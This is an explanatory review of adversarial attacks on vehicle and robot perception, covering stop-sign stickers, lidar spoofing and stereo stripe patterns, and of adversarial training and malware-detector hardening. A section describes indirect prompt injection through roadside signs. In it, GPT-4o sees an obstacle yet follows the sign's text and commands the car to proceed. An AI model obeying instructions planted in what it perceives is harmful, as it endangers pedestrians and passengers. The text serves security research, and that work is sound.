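An error by a vehicle's object detector causes harm only if it persists through tracking, comparison with other sensors and planning, whereas a face matcher's result often decides by itself whether a door opens. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and ground robots, and traced how far each error could spread through the system. Two experts mapped each attack separately and then agreed on one version. The maps show which routes to a crash are plausible, but not how likely each one is.

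### Where an error can disappear

An attacker might want to hide a stopped car from an approaching vehicle, or to make the vehicle brake for a car that doesn't exist.

An attacker first has to get the pattern into the camera image, where it shrinks with distance. On a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, a sticker 10 cm wide covers about 17 pixels at 10 metres but fewer than 6 at 30 metres. A fine pattern that works close up may blur away farther off, even if the attacker used expectation over transformation to prepare for different views.

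The detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object. An attack has to push the confidence of every one of these boxes below the detection threshold to hide a car, but it only has to push one box above the threshold to make the detector report a car that isn't there.

Tracking software usually keeps an object for a short time after the detector loses it. If it keeps a car for one second, or 20 frames, an attack must hide the car for 20 frames in a row before the software drops it. An attack that hides the car in 90% of frames would have only about a 12% chance of hiding it in all 20 if the frames were independent. Consecutive frames look alike, so the true chance is probably higher. Tracking can also help an attacker who makes the detector report objects that aren't there, because once the software starts tracking a false object, it fills in the frames where the attack fails.

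How well a second sensor protects against an attack depends on how the software combines the two. If it accepts any object that either the camera or the lidar detects, an attacker has to fool both to hide a car but only one to make a nonexistent car appear. If it accepts only objects that both detect, fooling one sensor is enough to hide a car, but making one appear requires fooling both.

The planner ignores objects that don't affect the vehicle's path. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, a phantom causes hard braking only if it seems very close, and attackers struggle to create lidar phantoms within 5 metres of a modern sensor. A moving phantom may not need to be that close. If it appears to be heading into the vehicle's lane, the prediction software can forecast a position directly ahead of the vehicle a few seconds later, and the planner brakes for that position. A separate emergency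 braking system or a human driver may still prevent a collision with a hidden object, but neither can easily undo a sudden stop.

### Stickers on stop signs

The best-known attack on vehicle perception comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, who put black and white stickers on a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), they reported that a research classifier classified the sign as a speed limit sign in most frames filmed from a moving car. The classifier received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign first. Press reports on the preprint in 2017 nevertheless warned that stickers could confuse self-driving cars.

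Lu, Sibai and colleagues had objected to such warnings in a 2017 paper titled *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They photographed altered signs from various distances and angles, and a network recognized most of them correctly. They argued that a moving car would misread a sign only within a small range of distances. They also reported that stickers designed for a classifier didn't fool standard detectors.

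Later work answered part of this objection. Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle that fooled a classifier from many angles. Lu and two of his co-authors themselves built stop signs that fooled detectors, and Eykholt's group published a version of its attack for detectors in 2018. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives that version's reported success rate as 63.5% on the detector it was built for and 18.9% on another. These experiments showed that a moving camera doesn't automatically defeat an attack, but they used research models, so they couldn't show what a production car would do.

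### A test on four production cars

Wang and colleagues ran that test with attacks published by Eykholt and colleagues (2018), Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). Each attack hides a sign from the detector by covering part of the sign with a printed pattern. All three had transferred between research models in physical tests, and Jia and colleagues had also reported success against one unnamed commercial car. None of the groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt versions matched or came close to the published success rates, and one did considerably better.

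Wang and colleagues computed each attack on two surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, without any knowledge of the cars' own models. They tested four of these five cars, and agreed with the manufacturers not to say which four: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs, and one recognized both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogates, there were 30 combinations in total.

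Each run started about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign and just as it passed a speed limit sign. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
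| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 never succeeded. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the car that recognized both types of sign. One used Eykholt and colleagues' attack computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other used Zhao and colleagues' attack computed on YOLO v5. Swapping the surrogates made both attacks fail. The attack with the best published transfer rate never worked, so success on research models did not reliably predict success on these cars.

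The 51.6% average comes mostly from counting frames in which a research model missed the sign, while the 6.67% average comes from counting whole approaches by a car. An attack could therefore hide the sign in half the frames and still fail on every approach.

Three runs per combination are also very few. An attack that worked on 30% of approaches would fail three times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the 28 may sometimes work. But since all 84 runs failed, probably few of them have a substantial success rate. Wang and colleagues drove only at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, and recorded what the dashboard displayed, not whether a car braked.

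They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is too generous because it includes every car sold by all five candidate brands. They tested one model each from four of those brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

### Signs that the car remembers

The failures may occur partly because many cars keep a sign in memory after they stop detecting it. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each of four parked cars for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four still treated the sign as present in every run, even after 60 seconds, and cleared it from memory only once they had passed its position. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

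This memory makes hiding a sign much harder than inventing one. To hide a sign, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. To invent a sign, the attack has to work only once. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack works 90% of the time at each:

hiding: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

inventing: 1 − 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 100%

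If the moments were independent, an attack that worked 20% of the time at each one would still cause a false sign detection on about 89% of approaches. But they aren't independent, since a pattern that fools the detector at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19. If all ten moments always gave the same result, both attacks would succeed 90% of the time. Success rates on real cars should fall between these two cases.

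The same reasoning suggests that driving at 5 mph made the hiding attacks look weaker than they are. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the detector had one chance per second to spot the sign, and the attack had a 90% chance of preventing detection each time, the sign would stay hidden throughout the approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about 66% of the time at 30 mph.

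Memory can't explain all the failures, however. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks, and both successful attacks were against a car that did remember them. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own models probably matter too. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

### Success rates under the new measures

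Most earlier studies averaged an attack's success over all frames or distances. Wang and colleagues propose two measures that take memory into account. They divide the distance d at which the car can detect the sign into n segments, and write fᵢ for the attack's success rate in segment i. If the car travels at speed v and needs time t to memorize a sign, it has m = d/(vt) chances to do so. Then

success at hiding = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n)

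success at inventing = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

where ∏ means that the terms for all the segments are multiplied together.

When computed with full access to the detector, Eykholt and colleagues' attack hid the stop sign almost always beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate over all distances was 56.8%. At 30 mph, with half a second needed to memorize a sign, the new measure gives about 2%, because the car would almost certainly detect the sign as it came closer.

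The table below compares the two ways of measuring the hiding attacks on a stop sign. The transfer columns give averages over six research models that the attacker had no access to.

| Attack | White-box, old average | White-box, new measure | Transfer, old average | Transfer, new measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
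| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Under the new measure, two of the attacks do better in transfer than with full access to the model. This is because each white-box attack nearly always failed over a short range of distances, and one such gap is enough to make the attack fail for the vehicle's whole approach. The transfer results were more even across distances.

The new percentages are rough estimates that assume independent moments and depend heavily on t. Wang and colleagues know only that the cars can memorize a sign within one second, so they averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. In the 30 mph example, increasing t from 0.5 to 1 second raises the result from about 2% to about 15%.

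The new measures also reverse the ranking of two attacks by Zhao and colleagues. Their hiding attack had the higher average success rate over frames, but under the new measures their inventing attack succeeds 87.6% of the time with full access and 64.2% in transfer, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding. Zhao and colleagues had also designed a refinement to make invented signs work at more distances. It raised the old average from below 70% to above 80%, but the new measure only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already worked at least once on nearly every approach.

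A later result on production cars supports the idea that inventing a sign is easier. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that detectors mistake for traffic signs. They report a 97% success rate on the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands. In simulation, their pictures caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while earlier attacks never did. Two of the researchers also worked on the four-car study, so independent replication would be useful.

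A car could catch this kind of error if its map showed no stop sign at that spot. But Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any source of sign information other than the camera.

### False and missing lidar points

Lidar produces a cloud of points, each marking a spot that reflected a laser pulse. An attacker can fire laser pulses at the sensor to add false points or stop it from recording real ones. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the vehicle's software. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early attack injected 140 points, a later one injected 4,200, and another used electromagnetic interference to inject 16,000. The 4,200-point device made two older detectors report a phantom object 51% to 98% of the time.

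To test newer detectors, they simulated both kinds of attack on recordings from 195 drives by Waymo vehicles. They added 100 to 1,000 points in the shape of a car, or removed 90% to 100% of the points in the direction of a real car. Each attack lasted up to 3.2 seconds, long enough to test detectors that combine up to 32 frames.

Detectors that did better on ordinary driving data were generally better at finding a car after most of its points had disappeared, but they were also more likely to detect a fake car. Across nine detectors, resistance to one attack correlated with vulnerability to the other (R² = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). Zhang, Panse and colleagues trace the vulnerability to fake cars to a common training method that copies cars from one recording and pastes them into others. A detector trained this way learns to accept car-shaped groups of points added to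 a scene, including those added by an attacker.

This benchmark tests the detectors alone, so it doesn't show whether a planner would brake. It also assumes that the laser equipment works as well on a real road as in the experiments used to calibrate the simulation.

Attackers may be able to fool a lidar with flat mirrors instead of lasers. In experiments described in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors redirected the lidar's own beams, creating phantom obstacles or hiding real ones. The errors also disrupted Autoware, an open-source driving system.

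### An object that camera and lidar both miss

Combining sensors is supposed to protect against these attacks, since lasers aimed at a lidar needn't affect the camera, and a sticker hardly affects the lidar. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged this by changing an object's shape, which affects both sensors. They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface by up to 2 cm along each axis. They chose these movements by simulating the camera image and the lidar points and following the gradients of both detectors, which required full access to the detectors.

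They tested three kinds of object in 100 recorded road scenes, using every pairing of two lidar detectors with two camera detectors. Three of these four detectors came from versions of Baidu's open-source Apollo driving system. An attack counted as successful only if both detectors in a pair missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it. Attacks with cones and benches succeeded in every scene, and those with toy cars in 91% to 97%. A cone with random dents of similar size fooled the detectors only 8% of the time, so the particular shape caused the failures. Objects designed to fool one pair of detectors also fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time.

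Those scenes combined real recordings with simulated objects. Cao and colleagues then ran three further tests:

| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo in a driving simulator | 0 collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |
| Lidar on a real car, 75 cm cube | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Camera and lidar on a miniature road, cone | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Detected at 2 of 20 positions |

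The simulator result is the most direct evidence that an attack on detection can also affect tracking and planning. Both detectors missed the cone in every frame, so the tracker had no earlier detections to use and the planner received no obstacle to brake for. But all 100 runs repeated one situation, a single-lane road at 30 km/h, so they don't show how often the attack would cause a collision on other roads.

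No test combined a full-size object, a real camera and a real lidar, because the researchers lost access to their vehicle. The attack on the real car also targeted an older Apollo model than the one used in the simulator. A separate radar-based emergency brake might have stopped the car, though Cao and colleagues cite a study in which such systems in popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes.

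Fooling one sensor can be enough to deceive a neural network that combines data from two. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of lidar attacks, describes an attack that changed only the lidar points and still deceived a model that also used a second sensor. In another experiment it covers, attacking both sensors worked better than attacking either alone. A second sensor therefore makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on whether the software can detect when the two sensors disagree.

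### Stripes that shift stereo depth

Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures its disparity, the difference in its horizontal position. The distance to the point is

Z = F × B / s

where F is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and s is the disparity. Suppose F is 1,000 pixels and B is 0.12 metres. An object 10 metres away then has a disparity of 12 pixels.

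Now suppose the object has vertical stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. A stripe in the left image matches the neighbouring stripes in the right image as well as it matches the correct one. The object appears to be 15 metres away if the software chooses a disparity of 8 pixels, but 7.5 metres away if it chooses 16.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used this ambiguity to control the distance that stereo systems reported. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested another commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo with lidar. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving system. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

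Cao and colleagues' cone attack needed thousands of gradient calculations and full access to two detectors. Here the attacker needs no gradient or surrogate model, because simple repeating patterns work on very different systems. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) explains that the problem can also arise naturally, for example from the stripes of a fence. It would therefore need fixing even if nobody attacked a car.

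Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences didn't help, so they designed one that checks the similarity scores of possible matches and suppresses depth estimates when the scores indicate a repeated pattern. The vehicle could then rely on another sensor or on an unambiguous part of the object, such as its edge. This addresses the cause more directly than training on more examples of stripes, since the two images may not contain enough information where the pattern repeats to tell which distance is correct.

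### Driving models that read text

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. DriveLM, for example, gives such a model images from six cameras and asks it a series of questions about the scene, ending with what the car should do. Common-sense knowledge can help the model in unusual situations, but the model can also treat words in the scene as instructions. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions into material the model examines instead of sending them directly, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

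In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues searched for short messages and colours for signs that would make a model give a chosen command, such as "turn left" while pedestrians were crossing. They needed only the model's answers and knowledge of its task and standing instructions. With OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, the signs succeeded 81.8% of the time on the images used to design them. The table shows results on new images and how often each model gave the attacker's chosen command without a sign.

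| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

Accounting for the baseline error rate matters a lot for InternVL, a smaller open model. On DriveLM, the sign added only about 18 percentage points to InternVL's rate of wrong commands, compared with about 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is more vulnerable on new images because it reads text better.

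This attack can work even when the model perceives the scene correctly. In the robot test, GPT-4o noticed the obstacle, read the sign correctly and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision. It still gave the command to proceed, reasoning that the sign suggested it was safe. A detector robust to every small perturbation would not prevent this, because the mistake is trusting the sign.

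The choice of words mattered more than the visual design. In a separate DriveLM test where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, optimized words in plain black and white succeeded 66.2% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 58.3% for random words in optimized colours and 84.2% when both were optimized. Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby might not understand the instructions.

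The DriveLM test used still images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with the signs added digitally. It scored the model's recommended action, not the movement of a car, so the 81.8% isn't a crash rate. Burbano and colleagues didn't test a production car or a model trained specifically for driving. Their robot test used printed signs and a real camera, but the vehicle was small and drove indoors. They ran a full simulation only for a drone, which landed on an unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

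A production system could also check the model's command against a separate obstacle detector and block it if it would drive the car into a pedestrian. The pipeline that Zhang, Luo and colleagues analysed has separate stages where such a check could go, but their review leaves out systems built around a single large model. In those systems, one wrong output may go straight to the controls unless the designers add an independent check.

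Filtering out all text would stop the attack but leave the car unable to follow a temporary road sign or a written warning held up by a worker. Accepting instructions only from authenticated sources would cause the same problem, because a car on a public road has to respond to strangers. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system should instead judge whether an instruction makes sense in the current situation. They propose filters and additional training for this but have not tested either.

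## Adversarial training: how it works and where it stops

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. It is the most widely studied defence, and researchers have developed it mainly for image classifiers, where they can set a limit on how far an attacker may change each pixel. No such limit exists for a forehead patch, a road sign or a rewritten malicious program, so good results on images may not carry over to these attacks.

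### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to lower the average loss on the training data. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each input with the highest loss an attacker could reach within the budget:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. A training step on images goes as follows:

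1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random perturbation to each.
2. Run PGD, often for ten steps, against the model as it currently stands.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss.

The next step needs new adversarial examples because the model has changed.

In the three-feature example, the weights are (1.5, −2, 0.5) and b is −0.6. An attack with a budget of 0.2 turns the input into (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), which scores −0.1, so the classifier misclassifies it. One training step with a step size of 0.5 changes the weights to about (1.71, −1.90, 0.55) and b to −0.34. The best attack on the new classifier produces the same altered input, which now scores 0.38, so the attack fails. More than half of this gain comes from the increase in b, which raises the score of every input, including those in the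 second class. Training examples from that class push b back down.

The attack on a linear model lowers the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so each nonzero weight makes the drop larger. If a feature typically differs from zero by less than ε, an attacker can reverse its sign, and giving it any weight lowers the worst-case score. Adversarial training therefore pushes such weights towards zero.

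### Computing cost

Ten attack steps take ten forward-and-backward passes through the network, and the parameter update takes an eleventh, whereas ordinary training needs one. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the compute at nine times that of ordinary training. Their figure is probably below eleven because an attack step needs the gradient only for the input, not the parameters.

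"Free" adversarial training, which Awad and colleagues used for their 36 networks, trains on the same batch several times in a row and uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the parameters. Developers can then go through the whole dataset fewer times, with a modest loss in robustness. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a network trained this way has a robust accuracy of 41.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network of the same design.

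### The best results on images

The table shows how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved under an L∞ perturbation budget of 8/255. Each figure is the lowest that RobustBench lists for that network.

| Year | Main addition | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues' original method | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
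| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last row shows Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which still held the record in April 2026. MeanSparse, a later method, modified that network after training and raised its score under AutoAttack to 75.3%. An attack adapted to the modification then reduced the score to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's.

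On ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) checked the published accuracy of four leading robust networks on 1,000 images. The best, a transformer called Swin-L, correctly classified 79.7% of the unaltered images and 62.3% under AutoAttack. With 1,000 images, the second figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

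### Scaling and the comparison with people

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and used image generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, of which the simplest is

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

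where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while E remains however large they become. Better synthetic images also reduced E.

The formulas showed that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters reached a robust accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the old one, which had 267 million. A developer who wants an even smaller network can halve the best size by using about 10% more training compute.

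But scaling doesn't solve the problem. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The record network took more than 10²¹ operations. The forecast is very uncertain because it extends up to a billion times beyond the experiments, although two versions of the formula gave similar values of E.

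Bartoldson and colleagues' network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the team then tried to classify the same altered images and got about 64% right on average, which was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

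They judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. By the definition at the start, such images aren't adversarial examples, because the true class has changed. Without them, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%. Earlier work had found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so this problem probably grows as networks improve. It also affects training, since the attack in step 2 can make a picture of a horse look like a dog, and step 3 then trains the network to label it a horse.

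The match between 90.5% and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. Only three people took part, and all of them were involved in the research. They might have misclassified some of the 7,371 images they never saw, which would lower the figure. The attack also targeted the network, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them.

Reznik and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 60 people and 1,008 images. They searched for images that pairs of robust ImageNet networks confidently classified differently, such as one that the first network labeled a lion and the second a race car. Participants chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched their choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time.

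The networks' average agreement with participants had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two agrees with any given choice. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was closer to people than the others. A better test involved 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These networks agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks still respond to these images differently from people, even though they resist small perturbations.

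### Lower accuracy on unaltered images

Suppose one strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, indicates the correct class 90% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features are each offset by an average of 0.023 towards the correct class, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.047 towards the wrong class reverses the average and reduces accuracy to about 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without this attack. Adversarial training favours the second classifier, even though its accuracy on clean data is nine percentage points lower.

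In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of clean accuracy by comparing robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Of the 186 robust models, 184 had such a match. The other two, both in the CIFAR-10 group with the L∞ budget, are included in the table's mean clean accuracy but not in the mean loss.

| Images and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean loss compared with ordinary models |
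|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points |

The loss is greatest on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 figure is less reliable than the others because most of the models had no ordinary model of the same design to compare with. Among the ten that did, the mean loss was 14.0 points. Bunzel also compares the robust models with the best ordinary model on each dataset, which gives losses of up to 29.5 points, but much of that gap comes from better designs rather than adversarial training.

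These averages include many older models, and newer ones lose less accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy of 93.7% on CIFAR-10, about one percentage point below the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison. However, it needed hundreds of millions of extra images that the ordinary network did not have.

Developers can also choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Bartoldson and colleagues used a loss called TRADES:

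L(x, y) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities p move under attack, and β sets the term's weight. Suppose a model with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 before the attack and 0.6 after it. With β = 5, the value they used, the first term is 0.11 and the second is 1.13, so training will mostly act to make the output more stable. A smaller β would favour accuracy on unaltered images.

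A third approach combines an ordinary network with a robust one. On RobustBench, MixedNUTS, which takes this approach, reaches a clean accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 69.7%. The 2023 network in the first table has the same design as MixedNUTS's robust half, was also trained on 50 million synthetic images, and reaches 93.3% and 70.7%. Mixing therefore appears to raise clean accuracy by about two points and lower robust accuracy by one, but it requires running two networks.

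### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, a network trained for a long time on the same images keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy on a separate set of attacked images starts to fall, but that doesn't supply the information the network lacks.

More training data greatly improves robustness, as the theory of Schmidt and colleagues would suggest. RobustBench lists two versions of one large network from the same 2020 paper. The version trained only on the standard CIFAR-10 images has 57.1% robust accuracy and 85.3% clean accuracy, while the version trained with extra images has 65.9% and 91.1%. Extra data can also matter more than network size. A small network trained with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.5% robust accuracy, while a much larger one trained on the standard images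 reaches 53.4%.

In their scaling experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues generated so many images that a network trained on almost every one only once, so it had little opportunity to memorize them. Image quality then became the limit, and networks trained on poor images stopped improving sooner. With good images, a network reached 71.7% without training directly on any of the original images. This remedy depends on a generator that produces realistic examples with correct labels. Such generators exist for small photographs, but it's much harder to generate working malware.

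### Larger and different changes

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of changes used in training. Awad and colleagues' networks and the hardened file-type model in the Gmail study failed on most inputs when the attacker used a larger budget than the one used in training.

Changing how perturbations are measured can reduce an adversarially trained network's robustness as much as enlarging the budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.009, well within an L∞ budget of 8/255 (0.031). But an attacker can also apply the whole 0.5 to a single value, which is 16 times the L∞ limit. A patch or sticker is an extreme case, since turning even one pixel from black to white exceeds the limit by a factor of 32. Training under the L∞ budget includes no changes this large.

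*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes the MultiRobustBench benchmark, which tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across all attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. This is a harsh standard, because a single successful attack counts against the model and the result depends on how strong the strongest attack is. Still, it shows that robustness to one type of change is a poor guide to robustness to all of them.

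Bad weather can cause the same trouble. In *RobustBench*, the documentation for the leaderboard's software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, a much larger change than 8/255. Adversarial training does help on average across the full set of corruptions, which includes other kinds of damage, so a developer has to test the conditions that matter for the application.

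A developer can train a model on several types of attack at once or retrain it as new ones appear. *Auto-ART* describes work on retraining. With either approach, the developer needs an example of an attack before training on it.

### Hardening malware detectors

For malware, the easiest training examples to make are altered lists of features, because nobody has to build or run a file. According to Pierazzi and colleagues' proof, a detector that resists every feature change a real file can undergo will also resist attacks that use real files. But it is hard to know which changes a real file can undergo. A limit on each feature, like the one in Alevcan and colleagues' attack, allows some impossible files and excludes some easy edits. A detector trained within such limits could look robust in feature space but still be vulnerable to those edits.

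McFadden and colleagues avoided part of this problem. Their training examples were also lists of features, but each list described a malicious Android app with particular pieces of working code added. They hardened seven types of detector in 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attack policy against the current detector, collected every altered app that evaded it, and retrained the detector with those apps included. New examples became scarce as the detectors improved, so the team doubled the length of the attack training every five rounds.

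For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, which always picks the piece of code that lowers the malware score most. The table gives the average share of malicious apps that evaded the hardened detectors. Both attackers had full access to the detector.

| Attack used for hardening | Evasion by the learned policy | Evasion by Pierazzi and colleagues' attack |
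|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Hardening with the learned policy gave better protection on average, even against Pierazzi and colleagues' attack. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety. The policy tries many combinations during training, while Pierazzi and colleagues' attack keeps choosing the same few pieces of code, so the detector learns to recognize only those. Results varied widely between detectors. Both attacks still evaded a linear detector about 100% of the time after it was hardened with Pierazzi and colleagues' attack. One neural network hardened with the learned policy still missed 51.2% of apps altered by Pierazzi and colleagues' attack.

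The protection largely disappeared when the attacker could add pieces of code that had not been used in the hardening. McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with only half of their collection of code pieces. When the attacker was limited to the same half, the learned policy evaded the detectors 8.7% of the time. When the attacker had the full collection, it succeeded 91.3% of the time. The detectors had learned to recognize particular additions rather than to ignore additions that have no bearing on whether an app is malicious.

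In the first month, hardening also made the detectors slightly less accurate on unaltered apps, lowering their average F1 score from 80.4 to 74.8. One linear detector lost almost 18 points, while a random forest lost less than two. Over three years, the hardened detectors did a little better than the originals, perhaps because the altered apps resembled some later malware.

A deployed detector also needs regular updates as malware changes. McFadden and colleagues updated theirs every month with 400 newly labelled apps and measured accuracy and evasion over three years.

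| Detector | Average F1 score | Evasion by a fixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Updated monthly | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened once, then updated monthly | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Updated and hardened monthly | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates gradually undid the hardening, so a company that hardens its detector once and then retrains it as usual would lose much of the benefit. The 0.1% and 0.6% success rates are too optimistic because the attack policies stayed the same. A policy newly trained against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time.

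### Training on malware that does not exist

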